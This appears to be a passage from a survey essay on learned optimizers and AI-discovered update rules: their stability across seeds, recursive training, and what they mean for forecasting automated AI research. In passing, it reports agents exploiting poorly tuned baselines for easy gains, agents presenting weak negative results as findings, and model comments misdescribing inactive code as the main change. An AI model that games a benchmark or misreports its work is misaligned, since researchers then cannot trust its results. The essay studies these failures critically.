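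### Readable code, erratic runs

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite up to five parts of three hand-designed algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN. These parts process observations, set value targets, measure the error of the value estimates, update the policy and add rewards for exploration. Each search had a budget of 240 programs. The search screened programs on short runs with one seed, retested the better ones on longer runs with two seeds, and trained the best five for up to a million steps with three seeds.

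The evolved programs had a higher average score than the starting algorithm on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The table shows the final score for each of the three seeds on six tasks. The first four are robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World collection, and the last two involve simulated walking and hopping robots.

| Task (algorithm) | Starting rule | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place (SAC) | 7, 10, 4 | 3, 2887, 4 |
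| Insert a peg (SAC) | 26, 5, 3425 | 4607, 3, 4617 |
| Open a door (SAC) | 3621, 3445, 1652 | 381, 4482, 4437 |
| Open a drawer (SAC) | 1493, 3989, 4049 | 4562, 4607, 4695 |
| Walk (SAC) | 626, 687, 726 | 974, 972, 967 |
| Hop (PPO) | 2128, 1510, 2122 | 3575, 3444, 3557 |

On pick and place, the evolved rule averaged 965, but none of its three runs scored close to that. The runs used the same code and differed only in the seed, so no one could tell from the code alone which one would succeed. Three runs are also too few to estimate the success rate well, and the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 91%.

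Yet the same kind of search produced some very consistent rules, such as those for walking and opening a drawer. The hand-designed starting rule could be erratic too, and training with it succeeded at inserting the peg with only one seed in three. The evolved rule had the larger standard deviation in 16 of the 26 combinations, a split that could easily be chance. As a share of the average score, its standard deviation was larger in 11 of the 24 combinations with positive scores. Overall, evolved rules were not clearly more erratic, and being readable didn't make either kind of rule consistent.

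Testing with only three seeds can also make a rule look much worse than it is. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the evolved DQN rule reached the goal with 8 of 10 seeds and the starting rule with none. An earlier test of the same rule with three seeds had two failures. If the true failure rate is 20%, about one in ten three-seed tests will have at least two failures.

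Li and colleagues also repeated whole searches, which few studies of learned rules do. They ran three independent searches on each of four SAC tasks and scored the best program from each search on a scale where 1 is roughly the top score. The standard deviation between searches was between 0.025 and 0.095. The average gains over the starting rule were 0.38, 0.42, 0.23 and 0.07, so on most of these tasks another search would probably have found a similarly good rule. Independent searches also often made similar changes. In 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, the language model had replaced the squared error with a loss that limits the effect of large errors.

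The search still raised the average on all nine tasks when it started from stronger open-source code, but the median gain was only 2.6%. Six of the gains were smaller than the combined spread between seeds.

Even careful readers can draw the wrong conclusions from code. All four DQN programs contained lines that never ran, and in three of them the language model's comments described one of these inactive parts as the main change. The PPO program for the hopping robot had a sign reversed, so it penalised varied behaviour where the usual algorithm rewards it. It still beat the starting rule with every seed, and its results were among the most consistent in the study, although a reader would probably expect the reversed sign to hurt exploration.

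Explanations made after the fact also need checking. When the researchers tried four of the programs on other tasks, three improved results on most of them, but one for a two-legged robot improved results on only two of eight. The researchers attributed this to its schedules, which change at fixed step numbers instead of at fixed fractions of the run. But every run in this test lasted a million steps, so both kinds of schedule would change at the same points. The timing of those changes may suit some tasks better than others, but this test can't separate that effect from the effects of the program's other features.

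All these programs also depend on settings outside the rule. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), which also describes evolving update rules as code, notes that settings that stabilise one rule often fail for another.

### Understanding a neural rule after training

A neural rule is harder to read, but people can measure it. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained optimizers with a memory on four small tasks, then studied the best optimizer for each. The largest task was training a digit classifier with 82,250 weights.

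They first froze the optimizer's memory in one state and plotted the update against the gradient, with the slope showing the effective learning rate. The curves flattened for large gradients, so the optimizers had learned a form of gradient clipping, a standard way to stop one huge gradient from causing a huge step.

Their second tool was to find memory states that stay the same as long as the gradient is zero. Close to such a state, the memory behaves almost linearly and splits into separate parts $v_j$, each of which follows

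$$v_{j,t}=\beta_j\,v_{j,t-1}+\alpha_j\,g_t$$

plus a constant. This is ordinary momentum, and the $\beta_j$ come from the Jacobian of the memory's update. If $\beta_j=0.9$, for instance, the influence of an old gradient halves about every 6.6 steps. In some of the optimizers, the main $\beta_j$ exactly matched the best hand-tuned momentum constant.

The optimizers also lowered their learning rate after large gradients, and two of them had learned a schedule that ran even without gradient input. Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they do not yet fully understand how these parts work together. They suggest that this kind of analysis could eventually show when a learned optimizer will work on a new problem, but they did not test such a prediction.

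Lu and colleagues replaced a neural rule with a formula. They first used evolution strategies to train a small network as PPO's drift function, mainly on Ant, and called the result Learned Policy Optimisation. Because its output depends only on $r$ and $A$, they could plot how strongly it pushes $r$ up or down for every combination of the two in a chosen range. They found two main differences from PPO. The push for good actions fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed limit. The rule also lowers the probability of bad actions only to a certain point, then pushes it back up, so the agent keeps trying them occasionally.

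They captured both features in a formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation:

$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\max\!\big(0,\;(r-1)A-2\tanh\tfrac{(r-1)A}{2}\big) & A\ge0,\\[4pt] \max\!\big(0,\;A\ln r-0.6\tanh\tfrac{A\ln r}{0.6}\big) & A<0.\end{cases}$$

A reader can calculate from the formula exactly where the rule switches from lowering a bad action's probability to raising it. With $A=-1$, the switch happens when the probability has fallen to about 56% of its old value. With $A=-3$, it happens at about 76%, so the rule allows a smaller decrease for the actions that look worst.

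In tests with ten seeds per environment, the formula performed about as well as the network. Both beat PPO in most of the robot environments, including ones absent from meta-training, and Lu and colleagues report that both also gave more consistent results between runs. The formula leaves out another feature of the plot, sharp spikes near $r=1$. Adding the spikes did not improve performance, but the researchers had to run the experiment to find that out.

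This method worked because a flat plot can show a function of two inputs. OPEN has 20 inputs, and the meta-network in DiscoRL has a memory that lasts for the agent's lifetime, so a similar plot would show only a small part of either rule's behaviour.

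## Learned rules that train other learned rules or change as they run

In most of the work described so far, a human-designed method, such as Adam or an evolutionary search, improved the learned rule, which then stayed fixed while it trained networks. But one learned optimizer can also train another, and some networks change how they learn as they run. In three experiments, learned optimizers trained other learned optimizers well for a while or in some settings, but not reliably enough to replace Adam. The few stability measurements of rules that change as they run show mixed results.

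### One learned optimizer trains the next

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) built a predecessor of VeLO and used Adam to meta-train it on about 6,000 small tasks, none of which involved training an optimizer. They then froze the trained optimizer and used it in place of Adam to adjust the meta-parameters of a new, randomly initialised learned optimizer. To track progress, they regularly used the new optimizer to train 100 networks, with five seeds each, for 10,000 steps.

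For the first 10,000 meta-training steps, the new optimizer improved about as quickly as it did when trained with Adam. This was a fair comparison because the researchers had picked Adam's learning rate for runs of that length. After those 10,000 steps, the new optimizer got worse and training diverged.

The frozen optimizer had been meta-trained on runs of 10,000 steps, and its failure began just as the run exceeded that length. The researchers suggest that meta-training on longer runs is needed. VeLO's later trouble with runs of more than 200,000 steps fits this explanation.

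The learned optimizer also depended on a hand-designed safeguard. The set-up for Adam limited each entry of the meta-gradient to between $-0.1$ and 0.1, and without this limit the learned optimizer made no progress. Metz and colleagues had expected the optimizer's internal limits on its inputs to be enough and could not explain why they weren't.

### Ten random optimizers and a selection rule

The 2020 optimizer was trained with Adam. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) did not use Adam. They started with a population of ten learned optimizers whose meta-parameters were random, and used randomly chosen members to train the others.

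Random optimizers are usually bad, so the researchers needed a way to favour the few useful changes. Roughly every three hours, they compared two randomly chosen members on 100 tasks and kept the better member's meta-parameters, along with the optimizer that was training it. Half the time, they then switched to another randomly chosen trainer. They also occasionally changed the number of steps in each unroll, to between 200 and 800.

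This selection limits the harm a bad optimizer can do. If an optimizer ruins the meta-parameters it is adjusting, they will probably lose their next comparison, and a better set will replace them. An optimizer that trains others well stays in use because its results win comparisons. The ten-day experiment ran one comparison every three hours, which comes to about 80 in total, or about 16 for each member. Selection is itself a hand-designed outer loop, though it needs only scores, not gradients.

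At first, the optimizers diverged or learned slowly. After several days they matched Adam with a single learning rate for all tasks. This improvement made them better at training each other, and progress sped up. They eventually beat Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. Forecasts based on early results would have been too pessimistic in this experiment and too optimistic in the 2020 one.

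The evidence comes from one population, and the ten curves aren't independent because members copied each other. The comparison with tuned Adam used the same kinds of task as the meta-training. Metz and colleagues cite earlier work to say that a population stabilises training, but they did not run the experiment without selection to measure its effect. Repeating the experiment would be expensive because it used 500,000 processor cores for ten days.

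### VeLO as a trainer of optimizers

VeLO was more likely to succeed because its meta-training tasks included training other learned optimizers. Its developers, Metz and colleagues, tested it on this task at three scales.

The smallest tests used VeLO to meta-train optimizers for a single image-classification task. When the meta-gradients came from evolution strategies, VeLO matched or beat Adam in two of three cases and diverged in the third. It did not beat extensively tuned NAdamW. When the meta-gradients came from differentiation, which can make them explode, VeLO matched or beat Adam in every case, but its training curves were considerably more unstable, even though each showed the median of five runs.

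The medium-scale tests used a mixture of four sets of 8-by-8-pixel images. VeLO matched tuned Adam when it trained a small optimizer that treats each weight separately. When it trained an optimizer with VeLO's own, more complex design, meta-training diverged. The researchers suspected noise in the meta-gradients, so they quadrupled the number of tasks averaged in each step. This made meta-training much more stable, but VeLO still did worse than well-tuned Adam.

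The developers tried to repeat VeLO's meta-training with VeLO in place of Adam, using about 4,000 machines and 20,480 tasks per step. The training quickly diverged. When they used VeLO to train an optimizer with the older 2020 design instead, that optimizer kept improving. They did not have the resources to study either result carefully.

They conclude that self-improving optimizers are "currently out of reach", because training an optimizer is too different from the tasks VeLO was trained on and the resulting optimizers tend to become unstable. The smaller tests had shown that VeLO's design was hard to train and that larger batches helped, but they did not settle what would happen at full scale, where training failed despite a very large batch.

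No later attempt to meta-train one neural learned optimizer with another seems to have appeared by December 2026. *RSI-Opt*, from October 2026, concerns recursive self-improvement by "optimizer agents", which differs from using a frozen neural rule in the outer loop. Learned optimizers are still generally meta-trained with Adam, which Moudgil and colleagues describe as the typical choice in their 2026 paper on Celo2. For their earlier optimizer, Celo, they tried AdamW with five learning rates and three seeds. *GradMetaNet* (2025) also used Adam, for 50,000 meta-training steps, five times as many as the 2020 optimizer could complete.

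### What recursion adds

A learned rule that trains another optimizer has to work with noisy meta-gradients and a jagged meta-loss, and the training may take more steps than the rule was trained for. A rule that works well on ordinary networks may therefore fail at training optimizers, as VeLO did when it was used to train an optimizer with the same design as itself.

Errors can also pass from one rule to the next. As a simple model, let $e_n$ measure how far the $n$th rule falls short of a good one. Suppose that using it to train the next rule passes on a multiple $r$ of this shortfall and adds a new error $c$:

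$$e_{n+1}=r\,e_n+c .$$

If $r$ is below 1, the shortfall settles at $c/(1-r)$, which is $2c$ for $r=0.5$. If $r$ is above 1, the shortfall keeps growing. With $r=1.5$, starting from no shortfall, it reaches about $113c$ after ten generations. This chain doesn't form when Adam trains every rule, because each rule has the same trainer.

Nobody has measured $r$ for learned optimizers, and it need not be constant. The 2020 and VeLO experiments used a frozen optimizer to train a second one, but didn't use the second to train a third. The 2021 experiment fed improvements back into training, but selection kept removing poor rules, which would lower $r$. These experiments show that one generation can fail, but not whether errors would grow over many generations without selection.

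Selection can also miss failures that occur only in runs longer than those used for comparison. An optimizer that does well on 10,000-step runs but fails on longer ones could be selected based on 10,000-step runs and then used to train other optimizers.

### Learning within a model's activations

A model can also learn without a separate update rule. During in-context learning, it uses a series of examples to make better predictions while its weights stay fixed. It stores what it learns in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the examples. The weights determine how the activations change, so they act as the learning rule.

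Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, studied when such a rule emerges. Their transformer received a series of labelled images and had to predict the label of the next one. The outer loop used Adam to minimise

$$M(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\phi(D_{1:j-1},x_j),\,y_j\big)\right],$$

where $D$ is a task, $D_{1:j-1}$ holds the examples so far, and $\ell$ measures the error in predicting the label $y_j$ of the image $x_j$. The meta-parameters $\phi$ are the transformer's own weights. To make many tasks from one set of handwritten digits, the researchers scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled the labels, differently for each task.

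The kind of rule the transformer learned depended on the number of tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them all, so further examples didn't improve its predictions. With more, it used the examples to identify which familiar task they came from, but this didn't help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, it learned from examples of new tasks too. After 99 examples, it correctly classified 74% of digits and 62% of pictures of clothing, which were not in the meta-training data. Gradient descent on the same examples reached 70% and 51%. The transformer's figures are averages over three meta-training seeds, published without the spread.

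These transitions make it risky to extrapolate from small experiments, because it is hard to predict how a model trained on many tasks will behave from one trained on too few. Early progress in a single meta-training run can be just as misleading. In one run, the meta-loss barely fell for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During the plateau, the loss on new tasks rose slightly as the model memorised small biases in its training data. Someone who fitted a curve to the first 30,000 steps would have forecast almost no further improvement.

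The outcome of a run after 50,000 steps, whether memorising, generalising or being stuck on the plateau, depended on the number of tasks and the batch size. Generalisation needed large batches, and enough tasks but not too many. Part of this pattern is predictable, because the plateau got shorter as batches grew, roughly following a power law, and longer as the number of tasks increased.

One cause of the plateau was $\epsilon$, the tiny constant in Adam's formula. A steady gradient of size $g$ produces a step of about $\alpha g/(g+\epsilon)$, which is close to $\alpha$ when $g$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. On the plateau, most gradients were small enough for $\epsilon$ to shrink the steps noticeably. At $g=\epsilon/100$, the step is only about 1% of $\alpha$. Reducing $\epsilon$ more than halved the length of the plateau. Using the same label shuffle for part of every batch removed the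 plateau, apparently because the model could first memorise something easy.

Memory size predicted how well a model learned more reliably than parameter count did. Very different designs performed similarly when they had the same amount of memory, which planners can measure in advance. But these tests provide little evidence about stability over long runs, since ordinary training can involve millions of examples. Kirsch and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate in recurrent models. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) builds on this work by using many small data sets from different domains, again to favour generalising over memorising.

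### Networks that change their own weights

In a self-modifying network, even the weights that determine how it learns can change. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a practical version of Schmidhuber's 1993 idea. At each step, the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_{t-1}$. The result contains an output, a learning rate $b_t$ and two vectors, a key $k_t$ and a query $q_t$. After rescaling, $b_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and the entries of each vector are positive and add up to 1. The matrix then changes to

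$$W_t=W_{t-1}+b_t\,\big(W_{t-1}q_t-W_{t-1}k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

This moves the matrix's output for the key towards its output for the query. Because the same matrix produces the key, the query and the learning rate, each change also affects how the matrix changes next. Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix $W_0$.

Rearranging the formula shows why stability isn't guaranteed:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\big[I+b_t\,(q_t-k_t)\,k_t^{\top}\big].$$

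Over many steps, the starting matrix is multiplied by a long product of such brackets, much like the product of Jacobians that makes meta-gradients explode. All but one of each bracket's eigenvalues are 1, and the other is $1+b_t\,k_t^{\top}(q_t-k_t)$, which can be almost as large as $1+b_t/4$. Irie and colleagues observed learning rates from 0.50 to 0.65 in their game experiments. At 0.65, part of the matrix could grow by up to 16% per step if the same key and query kept recurring. The key and query normally change, so this growth may never happen, but it is possible under the formula.

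The researchers were unsure whether the network would stay stable over whole game episodes. They trained it and four other designs on six ProcGen games, with three runs per design. On the training levels, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 between runs, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 for the other designs. On new levels, it averaged 20.0, compared with 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. Three runs are too few to rule out a moderate difference in spread, but there was no sign that self-modification made results erratic.

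The benefit also depended on letting changes accumulate. When the researchers reset the matrix every 50 steps, the score on new levels fell to 16.1, and most of the benefit disappeared. In the main experiment, they reset it only at the end of each episode, so the results don't show what would happen if the network kept modifying itself indefinitely.

In another test, the network had to classify a stream of images that switched from handwritten characters to photographs. Many configurations got stuck during training and never learned properly from the feedback, but this also happened to a network without full self-modification. The most important setting was batch size, which had to be large enough, as it was for Kirsch and colleagues. Irie and colleagues also note that a network's changes to itself are not guaranteed to keep serving the objective it was trained for.

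*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) brought self-modification to larger language models. Its design, called Hope, includes a part in which separate memories produce the keys, values, learning rates and retention factors (how much of the old memory to keep), and another memory stores content. Each memory also generates its own training targets. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Hope reached a perplexity of 14.39 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.60 for the next best design and 17.92 for a transformer. Hope also has a second new memory system, so self-modification may not explain the whole gain. The comparison gives one score per model and no spread between seeds, so it doesn't show how stable training was.

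Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, did test stability when they adapted this design to images. With simple matrix memories, each memory follows

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\big[a_t I-b_t\,(2k_t-v_t)\,k_t^{\top}\big],$$

where $a_t$ is the retention factor and $v_t$ the value. Suppose that each quantity is a single number, with $a=0.9$, $b=1$, $k=1$ and $v=-1$. The bracket is then $0.9-3=-2.1$, so the memory more than doubles in size at every step. If these values persisted, it would be over 1,600 times larger after ten steps. Since the memories also produce the next keys, values and learning rates, such growth can feed on itself.

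Peng and colleagues therefore limited the learning rate in two ways. The first limit keeps $b_t$ times the distance between key and value below $1-a_t$. In the example, this reduces $b$ from 1 to about 0.05, so the bracket becomes 0.75 and the memory shrinks. The second limit keeps $b_t$ at or below $2a_t/|k_t|^2$. They proved that with both limits, and keys no longer than 1, a memory's overall size cannot grow from one step to the next.

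Without the first limit, training diverged early in a network with 22 million parameters. Removing the second left the network's ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 82.3%. The first result shows that a self-modifying rule can fail without a limit that people worked out for it. It doesn't mean that Hope is unstable on text, because Hope uses small neural networks as memories instead of matrices.

With the limits in place, self-modification seemed to help only slightly. Accuracy was 81.7% when only the content memory could change, though the comparison again doesn't include the variation between seeds. The proof limits how large the memories can become, but not what they learn. The memories return to their starting values for each new image.

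## What this means for automating AI research

AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own, now search for better ways to train AI models, and some of what they find works. How much this weakens forecasts depends on how a new learning rule is used. People can freeze it and test it on many runs before relying on it. A developer can use a rule that did well in small runs for one run too expensive to repeat. Or a system can keep changing the rule that trains it, so that any test will have been done on an earlier version. In each case a developer will want to forecast the model's final loss, its abilities on real tasks, and its behaviour in safety tests, which cost much less to run on smaller models.

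### Rules that people freeze and test

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *OPTScientist*, used a language model in four roles to design an optimizer for transformers. A theorist proposed ideas, a designer wrote them as short programs in a restricted language, an engineer compiled and tested the programs, and a reviewer scored them. The winning rule, RS-MR, is a readable change to Muon. It rescales each row of the momentum matrix before making the matrix roughly orthogonal, and it shrinks the update for blocks of weights where the momentum and the latest gradient disagree.

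The researchers trained a language model with 1.1 billion parameters for 3,000 steps, on about 3.15 billion tokens. The validation loss, in bits per byte of text, was 0.7984 with RS-MR, 0.8029 with Muon and 0.8984 with AdamW. RS-MR had a lower loss than Muon at all 12 checks during training, and its final loss was 0.57% lower.

That lead is probably real, but it's small enough that confirming it takes repeated runs. For language models, the standard deviation between seeds has been around 0.1% to 0.3% of the loss, so chance alone typically shifts the gap between two single runs by 0.1% to 0.4%. If the 12 checks follow the same pair of runs, they aren't 12 independent comparisons. Li and colleagues also used long runs both to choose RS-MR and to measure its advantage, which can exaggerate that advantage. If a developer tries ten equally good rules once each, the best score will on average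 be about 1.5 standard deviations better than that rule's expected score. Measuring the winner on fresh runs removes this bias.

RS-MR was not the best candidate in the short runs used for the search. Its developers preferred longer runs because short ones can favour brittle rules.

Agents have found much larger gains in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In *A-Train*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 20 hours to speed up training for a particular model and device. The agent could change the learning rule and the code that runs it. The researchers then froze the program, refitted settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and tested it on new data. In four searches, the researchers kept the model and device fixed. Three of these used language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and one used a speech model. All four frozen programs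 met their loss targets on the main tests, 3.77 to 14.10 times faster than standard trainers that the researchers had tuned separately. Much of the speedup came from faster code, which needn't change what the model learns.

The loss was more predictable than the speed-up. One program was 6.97 times faster than the standard trainer on the data that guided the search, and 14.10 times faster on the new data. Another program's speed-up fell from 44.08 times to 11.60 times on the new data, and to about 4 times on three other data sets. A forecast based on the search results would have underestimated the first program's speed-up on the new data by a factor of two and overestimated the second's by a factor of almost four.

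When a developer can test a frozen rule on runs like the planned ones, the forecast of final loss weakens least, because the developer can measure the loss instead. Abilities can be measured too, though that takes more tests. Safety results weaken more, because the existing ones come from models trained with the old rule. Even with one rule, models from different seeds had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers. A new rule might also change behaviour systematically without changing the loss, so the developer has to run the safety tests again.

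### Whether gains on small models survive

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared 11 optimizers on language models of three sizes, from 130 million to 520 million parameters, then tested a few of the optimizers at 1.2 billion. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, which is a standard estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget. For the smaller models, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change helped.

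An optimizer's speed-up over AdamW is $D_A/D$, where $D$ is the number of tokens it needs to reach some loss and $D_A$ is the number AdamW would need to reach the same loss. $D_A$ is estimated from a scaling law fitted to AdamW's losses at each model size. The best optimizers reached a speed-up of 1.4 on the smallest model but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters.

Some published gains were not real. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, so a new rule could look twice as good as AdamW just because nobody had tuned AdamW. An agent rewarded for beating a baseline can also exploit poor tuning. Chen and colleagues found that agents spent much of a search tuning settings for easy gains, so the researchers took those settings out of the agents' control.

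Wen and colleagues predict from the losses of 16 runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though they did not train a model that large. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the family of optimizers that includes Muon. If its title is right, the gain shrinks partly because of the recipe for adjusting settings with model size, so anyone forecasting how a new rule will perform has to specify the recipe as well as the rule.

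The best optimizer also depends on how long training lasts. Muon did best at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but Soap and Kron, which also work on whole matrices, overtook it at eight times. Loss curves could cross as the learning rate fell, so the optimizer ahead halfway through sometimes finished behind. RS-MR's test used about 0.3 times the Chinchilla amount, counting parameters as Wen and colleagues do. Its lead there is weak evidence of how it would do in a run many times longer, and its large margin over AdamW would probably shrink, because early loss curves tend to exaggerate gaps.

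AdamW's best settings did extrapolate well. Wen and colleagues fitted formulas for the best settings on 12 combinations of model size and data, then used them to predict AdamW's settings at 1.2 billion parameters. The resulting loss was within 0.003 of the best that a full search found. A loss is easier to forecast than one rule's advantage over another, because the advantage is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose each loss forecast has an independent error of 0.2% and the true advantage is 0.5%. The error in the forecast advantage is then $0.2\sqrt2\approx0.28\%$, more than half of the true advantage.

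A model's abilities do not necessarily improve with its loss either. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, Muon still reached a given loss faster than AdamW, but models trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

Agents also meet this problem in their own research. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let an agent run about 100 experiments on the design of an image classifier over ten weeks. The agent kept any change that beat the current best design. Some choices that had helped small models did not carry over to larger ones, and relying on them wasted several experiments each time. The researchers changed the data and other conditions along with model size, so they can't tell how much of this was due to scale. They suggest recording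 the conditions under which each finding held and rechecking the most important findings whenever those conditions change. Their evidence comes from a single research run.

### A run too expensive to repeat

Whether a full-size test is worth its cost depends on how often the developer will use the rule. Chen and colleagues count the time saved over all later runs and subtract the time spent on testing. Suppose an ordinary run takes time $T$ and the new rule is $s$ times faster. Each later use saves $T-T/s$, and each full-size test costs $T/s$, so $n$ later uses repay $k$ tests if

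$$n(s-1)>k .$$

At $s=14.1$, a single use saves as much compute as 13 tests take. Wen and colleagues found a gain of $s=1.1$ on their largest model, and at that value more than ten later uses are needed to make up for the compute used in one test. Nobody trains ten more copies of their largest model, so the first full-size test is the training run itself.

Short tests at full size are a poor way to judge a changed learning rule. Chen and colleagues point out that the new rule can match the old one for many updates and later miss the target, or differ from it starting at the first update and reach the target sooner. When only the code has changed and the learning rule is the same, it is usually enough to time a few updates and check that they match the old code's.

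The developer therefore has to extrapolate from smaller models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that only larger experiments can establish that a result from small models holds at a larger scale. It cites a case where small models stopped being a valid guide for choosing training data once other training settings changed. Adopting a new update rule also changes the training settings, so a developer who does so may have to recheck earlier decisions about data. Large jumps in scale can still succeed, as when Celo2 trained a model about a million times larger than those in its meta-training.

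All three forecasts weaken, though not equally. To forecast the loss, the developer can fit a scaling law to smaller runs with the new rule, then watch the loss during the large run and stop if it leaves the expected curve. Forecasts of abilities are less certain because benchmark scores depend on more than the loss. Forecasts from safety tests on smaller models probably weaken most. If those models were trained with the old rule, the forecast must hold across a change in both rule and size, and the developer has no single number like the loss to check it against during training. Testing small models trained with the new rule avoids the change of rule, but the developer still lacks such a number.

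### Systems that change their own training

Parts of this loop already exist. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an agent that improved itself by changing its harness, the tools and instructions around the language model, without changing the model's training. The search for a better harness used a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, to choose between versions. On ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems, the improved harness also helped two stronger models. Gemini 3 Flash with the new harness outscored the much stronger Fable 5 with the old one, by 1858 to 1796. On MLE-Bench, which uses machine-learning competitions,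 the gains were smaller, and Fable 5's score stayed within one standard error of its original score.

If such a system can change its own update rule, an error in one change could make later errors more likely. In small experiments, learned optimizers have trained other learned optimizers well for a while and then failed, which gives some reason for concern.

Developers can make training easier to predict by freezing a learning rule and testing it across seeds and scales before using it. This works well when each model designs a rule for its successor and training waits for the tests, because each rule then stays fixed during training, however capable its designer. Testing a frozen version doesn't help if the rule keeps changing during a run, because each test then applies only to a past version, and forecasts of loss, abilities and safety behaviour all become less reliable. Restricting how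 far the rule can change, as was done to stabilise self-modifying image networks, can limit some of the damage, but it doesn't determine what the system learns.

Even with frozen rules, the reply assumes that testing keeps up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. At twice the pace, twice as much changes during a three-month set of tests. Outsiders can't check the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that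 METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only overall pace, so it can't be used to work out how much of the gain came from new update rules.

### How forecast errors add up

Suppose a developer forecasts ten generations of improvement in advance. Let the actual gain in generation $n$ be the predicted gain multiplied by $1+e_n$. The total gain then differs from the forecast by the factor

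$$(1+e_1)(1+e_2)\cdots(1+e_{10}).$$

If the ten errors are independent and typically 5% in size, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is about $5\%\times\sqrt{10}$, or 16%. If all ten are 5% in the same direction, they compound, and the total is either 63% above the forecast ($1.05^{10}\approx1.63$) or 40% below it ($0.95^{10}\approx0.60$).

Real errors are likely to fall between these cases. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the typical total is roughly

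$$5\%\times\sqrt{10+90\rho}\,,$$

which is 26% for a correlation of only 0.2. Several things push errors in one direction. Every generation may use the same small models to choose its rules, and picking the best score each time makes every gain look larger than it is. Gains may also shrink with scale. As an extreme case, take a developer who expects every generation to train 1.4 times faster, as on the smallest models of Wen and colleagues, and gets 1.1 each time, as on their largest. The forecast after ten generations is a factor of 29, and the actual gain is a factor of 2.6.

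Measuring the real gain after each generation prevents most of this. The developer then has to forecast only one step ahead, and the error stays near 5%. But this works only for what the developer measures. If each new rule slightly changes some behaviour that no test covers, those changes can add up without the developer noticing.

Small declines in quality can also add up if each new rule is compared only with the previous one. If a process accepts any new rule whose loss is at most 1% worse than the previous rule's, ten generations can make the loss about 10% worse. Chen and colleagues avoided this by comparing every new program's quality with the original reference and its speed with the latest version.

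### Where agents are strong and where they are weak

AI agents that invent learned rules may soon outnumber the people best placed to test those rules. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and the update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

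METR also gave models tasks that need more judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America also reports. Someone has to design an evaluation to find out whether a new update rule has changed a model's behaviour.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research but think that most evaluations of it measure only the verifiable part. Epoch AI likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and cautions that it may not extend to other work.

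Kapoor and colleagues rely partly on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three also co-wrote. That study gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 of model use per paper, plus computing time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors firmly rejected both results. The agents had tested ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both runs used less than half of the model budget. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers they were judging, and two papers are a small sample. A second agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the choice of model and tools probably doesn't fully explain them.

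This pattern suggests that agents working on update rules should keep getting better at lowering the final loss, because it is easy to check. They may improve less at deciding which scales, tasks and behaviours to test, because that question is open-ended. An agent that runs too few seeds, or stops at a convenient model size, can report a faster rule long before anyone knows what else the rule does. Stronger models may close this gap, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer ones.

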